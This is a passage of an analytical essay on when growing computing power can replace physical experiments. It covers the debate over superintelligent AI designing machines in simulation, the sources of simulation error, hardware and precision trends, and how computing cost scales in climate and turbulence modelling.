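# Moore's Law and Detailed Physical Simulation: When Computing Power Can and Cannot Replace Experiment

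## What is claimed, and what would a simulation have to do to replace an experiment?

A physical simulation is a computation that predicts what a physical system will do by stepping a mathematical model of it forward in time or solving the model outright. Weather services simulate the atmosphere, car makers simulate crashes, and chemists simulate molecules. These simulations all use computing power, which has grown for decades at a pace loosely called Moore's law, after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Experiments are slow and expensive, with no comparable trend of improvement, and faster chips don't speed up physical processes such as cell division. This raises the question of how much laboratory work growing computing power could replace.

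The claim that simulation could replace nearly all experiments comes up most often in debates about advanced AI, because some forecasts of very rapid change depend on it. The strongest version of the argument starts from the premise that physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter, and that nothing an AI would plausibly want to build, whether a drug, a motor or a microscopic machine, falls outside those laws. On this view, people still run experiments on such things because nobody has written software that applies the laws accurately to systems so large, and because running it would take far too much computing power. An AI better at programming than any human could write more efficient simulation code, and continued growth in hardware would provide the computing power to run it (one version of the argument, from 2022, allows twenty years). The AI could then test its designs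 in simulation and build only the one that works.

That is a claim about full substitution, in which a simulation replaces the experiment and nobody runs a test. A weaker claim is about partial substitution, in which simulation and better reasoning only reduce the number of tests. People on both sides of the debate shift from one claim to the other, and much of the disagreement disappears once the two are distinguished.

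### From mail-order machines to fewer experiments

The strong claim reached a wide audience through stories about the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which self-improving AI makes technical progress too fast for people to follow. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, quoted one in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. In it, an AI takes over the internet's idle computing power within hours. In a few more hours it solves protein folding, the problem of predicting what shape a chain of amino acids will take, and then emails orders to a dozen laboratories that make such chains. Two days later a courier delivers the parts, which assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced devices.

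Kelly linked the passage to *Why Work Toward the Singularity*, an essay from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay was circulating by September 2008. LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* lists it among the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-founded the institute.

The story includes manufacturing but no testing, and no batch fails. A laboratory would normally test whether each protein chain folds as predicted, whether the folded parts stick to each other and to nothing else, and whether the finished device responds to its controls. The AI in the story has to compute all of this correctly within hours, before anyone mixes the first two proteins.

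Later versions, into the 2020s, keep this outline, but their defenders can now point to AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts many protein shapes accurately without simulating the folding. Its success has made it harder to doubt, as critics once did, that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers.

The more general argument behind the story appears in a Singularity Institute essay, which the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, reprinted in *singularity summit 09* (2009). According to the essay, nobody can set an upper bound on what a superintelligence could do, because any proposed limit might have a simple workaround that our civilisation is too young to see. But people can set lower bounds. If they can see how more or faster human-like intelligence would solve a problem, then a smarter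 intelligence can probably solve it too, perhaps by a quite different route.

The lower-bound argument is sound for problems limited by how much thinking people can do, such as a proof that would take mathematicians two centuries. Its first step requires that people can already see that more thinking would be enough, and they can't see that when a problem is held up by missing measurements. So the argument doesn't extend to the mail-order machine unless someone first shows that all the necessary measurements exist, which is the point in dispute.

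AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, makes a more modest claim. Its entry on physical experiments, *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, accepts that experiments might be the limiting factor for a mind reasoning at millions of times human speed, but gives reasons to expect fewer and quicker ones. Humans rarely extract all the information an experiment contains. General relativity was already a good explanation of existing physics before anyone tested it specifically. Nanometre-scale experiments can be very fast because the distances are so short, and an AI could run many at once. It could also survey the possible routes to a technology and choose the one that needs the least experimentation, even if humans would have chosen another.

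The AISafety.info entry makes two brief but important qualifications. Running tests in parallel helps only when the choice of each test doesn't depend on a long chain of earlier results. Simulations can replace experiments when the outcome doesn't depend on fine-grained physics that is unknown or would take too much computing power to simulate. The strong claim is that nearly every experiment will eventually meet this second condition. The entry doesn't make that claim, and its argument doesn't depend on it.

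### Kelly's objection and the published reply

Kelly thought the mail-order story confused intelligence with work. He coined "thinkism" for the belief that enough thought will solve any problem, and he criticized a remark in the Singularity Institute essay that even humans could probably overcome the difficulties if they had a few hundred years to think. He argued that no intelligence could work out how a cell ages by reading everything ever published on the subject, because the literature does not yet contain the necessary data. No AI could study past nuclear experiments and produce a working fusion reactor within a day. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take time, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.

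Futurismic's *The perils of “thinkism”*, a blog post that appeared soon afterwards, took Kelly's target to be the assumption that a powerful enough computer could model the entire universe without correction from real-world evidence. That reading is fair, but Kelly's position on simulation is more specific and harder to dismiss. He expects that people will one day simulate an atom or a cell, and he grants that the simulation could run many times faster than the original. But he argues that the "testing, vetting and proving" of the model still has to go at the pace of the real thing. A simulated mouse might live out its two years in an afternoon, but somebody would have to keep real mice for two years to find out whether it aged the way they do.

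The fullest published answer is the essay *Think Twice* (2013), which splits the disagreement into two questions: how much data a given mind needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether experiments can run faster than humans are used to.

The essay argues that a better mind would need far less evidence than human science has needed. It gives cases in which people had everything they needed and failed to see it. Ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses about 2,700 years ago, but the microscope that revealed cells came only in the seventeenth century. Greek artisans built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about thirty bronze gears, around 100 BC, and nothing of similar complexity followed for 1,400 years. The essay also cites a study in which half the participants recognised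 Napoleon from a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits of information.

These cases are weaker than they look. Picking one possibility out of N takes at least log₂ N bits of relevant information, so a person who knows 8,000 faces needs only 13 bits to single one out. The 168 bits were plenty because the participants already knew Napoleon's face, and so had the data beforehand. As for the inventions, we can see in hindsight that the Romans could have made a balloon, but a Roman with the idea would still have had to sew one and see whether it flew. The essay also credits the scientific method with ending a stagnation in which people believed for centuries in the classical elements. That seems right, but it supports Kelly's position, because a large part of what changed was that people began to test their ideas.

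*Think Twice* is more convincing about speed. It lists four ways to accelerate experimental work: run each experiment faster, run it more efficiently, run many side by side, and choose the most informative ones. It describes an automated system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and imagines warehouses full of such machines. It also cites the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all arrived or matured within about six years. Money, staffing and urgency had increased, while natural processes ran at the same speed as before. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. And it disputes Kelly's assumption that extending human life would require a complete understanding of the cell, since repairing damage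 faster than it builds up might be enough.

All of that supports the weaker claim. In support of the strong one, the essay predicts that future computers will simulate everyday-sized objects atom by atom, for hours of simulated time, at an affordable cost, and that an AI will distil those runs into a few thousand rules of thumb so that it can skip the full calculation next time. The essay doesn't estimate how much computing this would take. It also concedes, in very nearly the same words as Kelly, that "real, physical experimentation will be needed to verify the performance of models".

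The two sides agree that somebody must check a simulation against the world, but they differ over how often. *Think Twice* treats the check as something done once. After a piece of a model has passed, the AI can use it at millions of times real speed, much as engineers now design large bridges by routine calculation. A reader made a related point under Kelly's repost of his essay. Economists, biologists and astrophysicists already work with "digital twins", detailed computer models of real systems, and for someone with a good enough model, experimenting on it is a form of thinking. The reader added that such a model won't cover everything. For Kelly, each new question needs a new check. Which view is closer to the truth depends on how far a model that has passed its tests on one set of systems can be trusted on a system nobody has built, and that depends on what goes into a simulation.

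### The parts of a simulation and the ways it can be wrong

A very small example has all the parts. A copper rod ten centimetres long, insulated along its sides, starts at a uniform 100 degrees Celsius. At time zero, someone presses a block of melting ice against each end, which holds both ends at 0 degrees. How warm is the middle of the rod after thirty seconds?

The simulation starts from an equation. Heat flows from hot to cold, faster where the temperature changes more steeply, and for a rod this gives

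∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

where T is the temperature, t the time and x the position along the rod. On the left is the rate at which the temperature at some point changes. On the right is a measure of how far that point differs from its surroundings, multiplied by α, the thermal diffusivity, which expresses how readily heat spreads through the material. For copper α is roughly one square centimetre per second. It is a parameter: the equation does not supply its value, so somebody has to measure it or look it up. The simulation also needs a starting state (100 degrees everywhere) and conditions at the boundary (0 degrees at each end).

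A computer can't store the temperature at infinitely many positions, so the programmer lays a grid along the rod, here with points one centimetre apart, and stores one number for each. Time gets the same treatment. With a time step of a quarter of a second the equation turns into a rule that a child could apply:

new T = old T + 0.25 × (left neighbour + right neighbour − 2 × old T)

The factor 0.25 is α times the time step, divided by the square of the spacing. The point one centimetre from the left end starts at 100 degrees, with neighbours at 0 and 100, so after one step it is at 100 + 0.25 × (0 + 100 − 200) = 75 degrees. After the second step it is at 62.5, and its right-hand neighbour has cooled from 100 to 93.75. After 120 steps, or thirty seconds of simulated time, the middle of the rod is at 6.46 degrees.

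Simulations of storms and car crashes work the same way, but with more equations and many millions of grid points. Some simulations track particles instead of using a grid. Molecular dynamics, the method that *Think Twice* aims to extend to everyday objects, stores the position and velocity of every atom and computes the forces between them. It then moves every atom to where it should be about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) later, and computes the forces again.

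The rod's equation is simple enough to solve exactly, and the exact answer is 6.59 degrees, so the simulation was off by 0.13. This is numerical error, which comes from solving the equations only approximately, and more computing power can keep reducing it. With points half a centimetre apart and a time step a quarter as long, the program does about eight times as much arithmetic and gets 6.56 degrees, which cuts the error to a quarter of what it was.

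Now suppose the copper is less pure than labelled, and its true diffusivity is ten per cent below the value in the program. After thirty seconds, the middle of the real rod will be at about 8.9 degrees, so the prediction is off by 2.3 degrees. That is about seventeen times the numerical error of the coarse grid, and a finer grid would not reduce it. This is input error, which comes from wrong or missing measurements of a system's starting state, composition or parameters.

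Or suppose the insulation lets heat pass between the rod and the room air. The equation has no term for that. With a million grid points, the program would give 6.59 to more decimal places, but the prediction would still differ from the thermometer reading. Model error is the error from equations that leave out or approximate part of the physics, and it remains however precisely a computer solves them.

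More computing can reduce model error as well as numerical error, because modellers often choose approximate equations when the full ones would take too much computing to solve. Chemists who want to know how electrons behave in a molecule usually rely on density functional theory, which approximates the exact quantum equations and takes less computing. On a big enough computer, they could drop the approximation and with it much of the model error. Computation could also replace some measured inputs. In principle, a computer could derive the diffusivity of pure copper from the behaviour of its electrons and atoms. These possibilities are the best support for the strong claim, which is that much of what looks like ignorance is only a shortage of computing.

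But no amount of arithmetic on the heat equation would reveal the leak in the insulation or the impurities in this particular rod, so someone has to examine the rod to find them.

### What experiments are for

Scientists use the word "experiment" for at least three kinds of work, and the case for using a simulation instead is quite different for each.

One job of experiments is to find laws or components that nobody knows about. Simulation cannot replace them here, even in principle, because a program contains only the physics and parts that somebody put into it. If the equations leave out a particle, no run of them will produce it. A simulated cell built from known parts will lack any signalling molecule that biologists have not yet discovered, and may still behave plausibly. A simulation can help expose such a gap when its predictions disagree with a measurement and the modeller has ruled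 out numerical and input error, but the evidence for the gap then comes from the measurement.

Simulations do, however, routinely find unknown consequences of known laws. Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, separates knowing a system's rules from knowing how the system will behave. One can find out by applying the rules step by step. To jump straight to the outcome, a predictor would have to be far more computationally powerful than the system itself. Wolfram argues that in general neither humans nor AIs have that advantage, because the system's own behaviour already amounts to a computation as sophisticated as theirs. If he is right, a superintelligence can't always replace simulation with reasoning. It sometimes has to compute every step, which makes the strong claim depend heavily on hardware. *Think Twice* offers a partial answer in its rules of thumb, and many systems do have reliable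 shortcuts (engineers can design a bridge without tracking its atoms), but Wolfram's argument is about the systems that have none.

Experiments also measure the inputs to simulations. Simulation can replace some of these measurements, because properties that follow from the laws of physics alone, as in the example of pure copper, can be calculated with enough computing power. Other inputs depend on the history of a particular thing, such as the impurities in one rod, the temperature of the Pacific this morning or the mutations in one patient's tumour. These have to be measured, because many different values would be consistent with the same laws.

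Testing a design is the job that simulation could, in principle, take over entirely. An engineer who knows the physical laws, the materials and the conditions of use can give a computer all the information required to calculate whether a wing will hold or a valve will stick. A physical test adds no new laws or inputs. It substitutes for a calculation that nobody could do well enough on a computer.

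These distinctions separate Kelly's examples, which may be why the argument over his essay was never settled. The collider searches for unknown physics, so he is right that thought cannot replace it. This doesn't contradict the strong claim, whose proponents hold that the physics an AI needs for practical purposes is already in the textbooks. The ageing cell is his best case, since biologists lack both a full list of its components and measurements of the ones they know. The fusion reactor is his weakest case, because physicists know the laws that a hot plasma obeys, and much of the difficulty is in computing what those laws imply for a given machine.

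A simulation can replace a test when its total error, from all three sources together, is smaller than the margin by which the design passes, so the accuracy it needs depends on the decision. In the rod example, if the diffusivity is uncertain by ten per cent either way, the middle of the rod will be between 4.9 and 8.9 degrees after thirty seconds. If the design requires it to be below 10 degrees, the whole range passes and no test is needed. With a limit of 7 degrees, the simulation can't show whether the design passes, and the engineer has to measure the copper's diffusivity more accurately or test the rod.

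The best argument for the strong claim is that a designer can choose the margin for error. An AI has to predict only the molecules it decides to use, and it can choose parts that are easy to compute and tolerant of error. If the energy needed to break a chemical bond is uncertain by five per cent, the machine can apply ten per cent more than the estimate, just as human engineers build a beam twice as strong as the calculation requires. Worst-case objections, such as the exponential amount of computation needed to simulate arbitrary quantum systems exactly, are much weaker against a designer who avoids those cases.

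But margins protect only against errors whose rough size the designer knows, and a designer can't allow for a leak that nobody suspected. Small risks also add up. A device with a hundred essential parts, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of working as predicted, works at the first attempt about 37 per cent of the time. Spare parts and fallback mechanisms raise that figure but make the device more complicated. If the first attempt fails, the AI looks at what went wrong and orders another batch. That may take only a few days, but the AI is then running experiments, so only the weaker claim describes it.

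Modellers also need to know how large a simulation's error is. Numerical error is easy to estimate by refining the grid and seeing how much the answer changes. Input error can be estimated by varying the inputs within their measured uncertainty, as with the rod. Rerunning the simulation doesn't reveal model error, because every run leaves out the same physics. Modellers find it by validation, which means comparing a simulation's predictions with measurements of the real system, and the comparison is most informative about systems similar to the ones measured. Bridge designers can rely on a long record of bridges that stood and a few that fell. The mail-order machine would be the first of its kind, so its designer would have to infer the model error from existing human measurements of other proteins. An AI would be guessing at the size of its own error on the first such device, though it might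 safely skip the test by the thousandth.

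## How fast is computing power growing, and how much of it can physical simulation use?

The strong claim depends on a hardware forecast, which varies widely with the trend used. Over the twenty years that the 2022 version allows, computing power grows by a factor of about a thousand if it doubles every two years, or about ninety million if it multiplies by 2.5 each year, as it has recently for the largest AI machines. Both rates come from real measurements of different things, and simulations can use only part of either kind of growth.

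### Moore's law and the end of faster clocks

Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, described what became Moore's Law in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). At the time, the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. That number had roughly doubled every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, such as wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Moore thought designers could get at most another factor of four that way, so he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years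 by the end of the decade.

Moore was counting components, and a chip with more components isn't necessarily faster. Computers sped up because smaller transistors also switched faster without making the chip hotter, for reasons that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains the arithmetic. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor κ, typically 1.4 per generation. Then κ² times as many transistors fit on the same area, and each switches κ times as fast. The energy per switch depends on the size of the wiring and the square of the voltage, so it falls by κ³. The heat from the chip changes by

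κ² (transistors) × κ (switches per second) × 1/κ³ (energy per switch) = 1

so a chip with twice the transistors and a faster clock runs no hotter than the old one.

This stopped working when engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. A transistor is a switch that leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts cut from the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. When thresholds were around 800 millivolts, the leakage was negligible. By the 90-nanometre generation, in the mid-2000s, it was adding to the chip's heat, and voltages nearly stopped falling. At a fixed voltage, the energy used each time a transistor switches falls only by a factor of κ. The product above is then κ², so each new generation running at full speed would give off twice as much heat from the same area. Air cooling can handle about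 130 watts per processor, and the fastest chips were already close to that.

Clock speeds therefore stalled. An Intel desktop chip from 2014 had about 11 times as many transistors as one from 2004, but its clock was only marginally faster, according to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip, and builders of large computers bought more chips. Most growth since then has come from doing more calculations at the same time.

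Transistor counts kept rising, but this took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated that keeping up the pace of Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971, with effort measured as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. An AI that could do the work of many chip researchers might supply the next such increase in research effort. But chip makers also have to test each new process in a fabrication plant, so faster thinking would not remove all the delay.

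### Current trends

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Growth was almost flat until mid-2024, then very fast as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. If growth of 49 per cent a year continued for twenty years, a fixed budget would buy nearly 3,000 times as much computing.

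The largest AI machines have grown faster than this because their owners keep spending more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and early 2025, about equally from more chips and better chips. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and power use by a factor of 2.0. On these trends the leading machine of 2030 would cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. If the cost kept growing at this rate for twenty years from the $7 billion machine of 2025, the leading machine would cost more than twenty times the world's present annual output. So spending won't produce the ninety-million-fold increase, and chips would have to improve far faster than they do now.

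Supercomputers for science have grown more slowly. The TOP500 list ranks them by Linpack, a test of how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, is first on the November 2026 list at 2.198 exaflop/s (TOP500, 2026). One exaflop/s is a billion billion arithmetic operations a second. LineShine's 13.8 million cores run at 1.55 gigahertz, well below the clock speed of a good desktop computer from 2014.

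The 500 machines on the TOP500 list together reach 19.57 exaflop/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), up from 2.43 exaflop/s in November 2020 (TOP500, 2020). The total has therefore grown eightfold in six years, doubling every two years, while AI machines growing at the rate Pilz and colleagues found would have grown about 240-fold. Growth slowed further in the last six months, when the total rose only 4.4 per cent and only 27 machines were new to the list, the fewest since it began in 1993. The organisers attribute this to AI companies buying up the chips and memory, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

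### How many digits a simulation needs

A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, and a common 16-bit format holds about three. Neural networks work well despite the lower precision, so AI chip designers have concentrated on shorter formats. Epoch AI estimates that raw operations per second grow by only around 20 per cent a year, with further gains from shorter formats and from circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices (tables of numbers).

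Simulations are often less tolerant of rounding because they add many small changes to large numbers. If the program for the copper rod stored temperatures in that 16-bit format, the values it could represent near 100 degrees would be a sixteenth of a degree apart. When a point should cool by 0.02 degrees in one step, the computer would round the result back to the old value, and the change would be lost. A finer grid makes this worse because it needs shorter time steps, so the temperature changes less in each one. With 64-bit numbers, the gap between values is about a hundred-trillionth of a degree.

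Nvidia's published peak speeds for its main data-centre chips show how far the two kinds of arithmetic have diverged. The figures are in trillions of operations a second.

| Chip | Year | 64-bit | 16-bit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 5.3 | 21 | 4 |
| V100 | 2017 | 7.8 | 125 | 16 |
| A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | 16 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 | 15 |
| B200 | 2024 | about 40 | about 2,250 | about 60 |
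| B300 | 2025 | about 1.3 | about 2,250 | about 1,700 |

Simulation benefited from the AI boom until 2022 because chips' 64-bit speed rose along with their speed at lower precision, but 64-bit speed then fell. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells with its own central processor, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or 37 times as much per dollar. Epoch measures performance in bit-operations, which favors arithmetic on short numbers. In native 64-bit arithmetic, the newer chip is about a quarter as fast as the P100 and delivers less than a twentieth as much performance per dollar.

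The AI industry nonetheless owns a lot of 64-bit capacity. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch estimate that the world's AI chips are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. That many H100s would have a combined 64-bit peak of about 1,000 exaflop/s, about fifty times the Linpack total of the whole TOP500. The real figure is lower because many of the chips are newer and have less 64-bit hardware. Even so, an AI with access to these data centres could run much bigger simulations than scientists can today.

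Programmers can also build precise arithmetic out of imprecise arithmetic. In a method that Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues published in 2012, the program cuts each 64-bit number into slices of a few bits, multiplies the slices on the fast low-precision circuits, and adds up the results. A 64-bit number has 53 significant bits, which make eight slices of seven bits. Multiplying two such numbers involves 64 pairs of slices, but the products of 28 pairs are too small to matter, so 36 short multiplications replace one long one. The method saves time on any chip whose short arithmetic is much more than 36 times as fast as its 64-bit arithmetic. In *DGEMM on Integer Matrix Multiplication Unit* (2024), Hiroyuki Ootomo, Ozaki and Rio Yokota used it on Nvidia consumer graphics cards to speed up a simulation of a quantum circuit by up to 4.33 times at full 64-bit accuracy. Nvidia now relies on the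 approach too. It advertises about 33 trillion native 64-bit operations a second for Rubin, its 2026 generation, and about 200 trillion for matrix multiplication with emulation.

Other simulations can do most of their calculations with fewer than 64 bits. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts switched its forecasts to 32-bit arithmetic in 2021 and used the computing time saved for finer vertical detail. Another approach is to solve the equations roughly in low precision, calculate the remaining error in high precision, and correct the answer, repeating until the error is small enough. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports that LineShine reaches 7.92 exaflop/s on a benchmark that allows this, 3.6 times its Linpack score. So the shift to low precision makes simulation harder to program and less efficient, but it isn't a fundamental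 barrier.

Memory is often a worse bottleneck. When a computer multiplies large matrices, it uses each number many times after fetching it from memory. The rule for the copper rod needs only a few sums for every three temperatures fetched, so a fast processor spends most of its time waiting for data. The same is true of many simulations of fluids and structures. A second benchmark, HPCG, imitates this kind of work, and TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) gives LineShine 22.00 petaflop/s, or 0.022 exaflop/s, which is one per cent of its Linpack score. The Japanese machine Fugaku had already reached 16.00 petaflop/s in 2020 and still ranks third. Since then, the best Linpack score has risen fivefold, but the best HPCG score has risen by less than 40 per cent. HPCG is designed to be hard on the hardware, and most real programs fall somewhere between the two benchmarks, but codes that resemble HPCG have gained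 very little speed in that time.

### Steps that have to run in order

Extra processors help only if they can work at the same time. A simulation can divide its atoms or grid points among many processors, but it must finish each time step before starting the next.

This problem is worst in molecular dynamics, because atoms in a molecule vibrate so fast that steps much longer than a femtosecond would miss the motion. One second of simulated time therefore takes 10¹⁵ steps. If a computer completes each step in a microsecond, the run takes 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. Ten times as many processors would let it simulate ten times as many atoms, but wouldn't shorten the run if each processor already had too few atoms to keep it busy.

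At a microsecond per step, processors have to exchange the positions of atoms, calculate the forces and move the atoms in the time light takes to travel 300 metres. In *Breaking the Molecular Dynamics Timescale Barrier Using a Wafer-Scale System* (2024), Kylee Santos, Stan Moore and colleagues simulated up to 800,000 metal atoms on a single chip the size of a dinner plate, with one core for each atom. They ran more than 270,000 steps a second, 179 times as many as Frontier, a supercomputer that exceeds one exaflop/s on Linpack. Frontier had plenty of spare arithmetic capacity, but it couldn't move data between its processors quickly enough to use it.

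The best-known machines for this problem are the Antons, which the New York company D. E. Shaw Research builds solely for molecular dynamics. Their chips have the force calculations wired into the circuits, and a custom network carries atom positions between them. In 2010 the company's researchers used the first Anton to simulate a millisecond of a small protein's motion. In 2014, Anton 2 could simulate a protein in water, 23,558 atoms in all, at 85 microseconds a day. Anton 3, which the company described in 2021, takes nearly a million steps a second on the same system. Each step can cover 2.5 femtoseconds because the program holds the fastest-vibrating bonds rigid. Anton 3 therefore simulates a little over 200 microseconds a day, and would need about 13 years to simulate one second.

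*Think Twice* predicted hours of simulated time for everyday objects. Anton 3 would need about 46,000 years to simulate one hour, even for a system as small as that protein. Specialised hardware might speed up each step by another factor of ten, perhaps more, but the time signals take to cross the machine limits how far this can go, and buying more chips doesn't help. The prediction will come true only if somebody finds a way to avoid calculating most of the steps.

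Researchers can already capture some slow events by running many short simulations in parallel. If a protein stays in one shape for a millisecond on average before it snaps into another, and is equally likely to do so at any moment, a thousand one-microsecond simulations will capture about one change in total. This method uses parallel hardware very well, but it fails when a process has to pass through a long series of slow stages, because none of the short runs gets beyond the first. Researchers can also treat groups of atoms as single beads, which allows longer time steps but adds model error, or train a neural network to predict the outcome directly, as with AlphaFold 2.

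The limit is also much less serious for larger objects. A car crash lasts about a tenth of a second, and engineers simulate it in steps of about a microsecond, so the simulation needs only about 100,000 steps. Sequential steps become a barrier when the fastest motion in the system is many orders of magnitude shorter than the process of interest, as is normal in a cell and would be normal in a machine made of proteins.

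### What better software can add

The strong claim also relies on an AI writing much better code, and the historical record is encouraging. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) timed a program that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. A simple version in Python, a slow programming language, took about seven hours. They rewrote it in a faster language, divided the work among the processor's cores, rearranged it to suit the memory, and used the chip's special instructions. The final version took 0.4 seconds on the same computer, more than 60,000 times faster. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years would take about 32 years to provide the same gain.

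An AI couldn't expect the same from most scientific simulations, because experts have already done much of this work on them. The final program also ran at about 40 per cent of the processor's peak speed, so further tuning could make it at most 2.5 times faster.

Better mathematical methods can go beyond that, because they reduce the number of operations. To find the steady flow of heat through a solid block, a program might divide it into a grid with 64 points along each side. The textbook method of elimination, adapted to such grids, needs roughly 64⁷ operations. Multigrid, developed in the 1960s and 1970s, corrects large-scale errors on coarse grids and then small ones on fine grids, and needs roughly 64³ operations. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 17 million times fewer, a gain that would take 48 years from hardware that doubles in speed every two years. But 64³ is the number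 of grid points, and any method that reports a temperature at every point must do at least that much work, so no programmer, human or AI, can repeat the gain for this problem. Leiserson and colleagues expect future improvements from software and algorithms to be substantial but uneven, with diminishing returns. An AI's large gains would come from problems where people still use methods far from the best possible, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

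## How much computing does each extra degree of detail cost?

With the most common method for simulating materials, a thousandfold increase in computing power, or about twenty years of Moore's law, is enough to handle ten times as many electrons. With a more accurate method it is enough for fewer than three times as many, and with an exact one it adds about six electrons to a small molecule. What separates these cases is the scaling exponent, the power p in a cost that grows as N to the power p, where N is the size of the system or the fineness of the grid. (The exact method is worse still, because its cost grows faster than any power of N.)

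### Clouds and eddies

On the copper rod, a grid twice as fine needed a time step a quarter as long. For moving air, the step has to be short enough that nothing crosses more than about one grid cell per step, so halving the spacing only halves the step. The atmosphere has three dimensions, so halving the spacing also means eight times as many points. With twice as many steps, the simulation needs 16 times as much computation. That takes four doublings of computing power, or eight years at two years per doubling. Going from a 10-kilometre grid to a 10-metre grid takes 1,000⁴ = 10¹² times as much computation, which is about 40 doublings, or 80 years.

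Computing needs sometimes grow a little more slowly in climate modelling. *Towards Specialized Supercomputers for Climate Sciences* (2024), an analysis of the weather and climate model ICON, estimates that each doubling of horizontal resolution multiplies the computing required by 8 to 16. The factor is about eight if the number of vertical layers stays the same. With a factor of eight, the same refinement takes 60 years.

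Global models have already achieved some of this extra detail. According to *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026), the SCREAM model simulates about 420 days of weather per day on a 3.3-kilometre grid, using 8,192 nodes of the Frontier supercomputer. At that speed, a thirty-year climate run would occupy most of the machine for 26 days. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025) reduces the grid spacing to about a kilometre.

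Grids this fine can represent thunderstorms directly, but low clouds over the ocean depend on air motions only tens of metres across. These clouds cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and climate models differ on how many will disappear as it warms, which affects their estimates of when warming will pass two degrees. According to CliMA (2017), a climate-modelling group led by Tapio Schneider at Caltech, the models most sensitive to carbon dioxide pass two degrees at a concentration of 470 parts per million, which the world will probably reach in the 2030s. The least sensitive models pass it at almost 600, which the world would not reach until around 2060. The group estimated that global models fine enough to resolve low clouds would not arrive before the 2060s, even on optimistic assumptions about hardware, and pointed out that by then observed warming will have shown how sensitive the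 climate is.

The forecast still looks about right. Refining a model's resolution from one kilometre to ten metres takes between a million and a hundred million times as much computing. If computing power doubles every two years, a ten-metre model that runs as fast as today's one-kilometre model would arrive in 40 to 53 years, between about 2065 and 2078.

The full simulation of the planet is still decades away, so researchers have been simulating small patches of sky. *Accelerating large-eddy simulations of clouds with Tensor Processing Units* (2023) used Google's AI chips for the largest simulations of low clouds up to that time, with hundreds of billions of variables, and compared the results with aircraft observations. Caltech's *Low-Level Cloud Loss Amplifies Global Warming* describes a later project that ran more than 7,000 simulations of patches at 500 places in the tropical Pacific,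 in four different months and under several combinations of warming and carbon dioxide. An earlier study had used 500 simulations, and studies before that had used only dozens. In the new runs, low clouds thin as the sea warms, which amplifies the warming, and Schneider says that researchers can now rule out a zero or dampening effect. The result covers only one region, and each patch takes its surrounding weather from a coarser global model, along with that model's errors.

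Engineers who simulate air flowing around an aircraft have a similar problem. How much detail they need depends on the Reynolds number,

Re = UL/ν

where U is the speed of the flow, L the size of the object and ν the viscosity of the fluid divided by its density. At a high Reynolds number, the flow breaks up into eddies, which break up into smaller eddies, until they are so small that viscosity turns their motion into heat. A direct numerical simulation, or DNS, uses no approximate formula for any of them, so its grid has to be fine enough for the smallest.

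The size of the smallest eddies follows from an argument that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1941. The big eddies pass energy down at a rate of about ε = U³/L per kilogram of fluid. The only length that can be formed from ε and ν is η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4), and substituting for ε gives

η/L ≈ Re^(−3/4)

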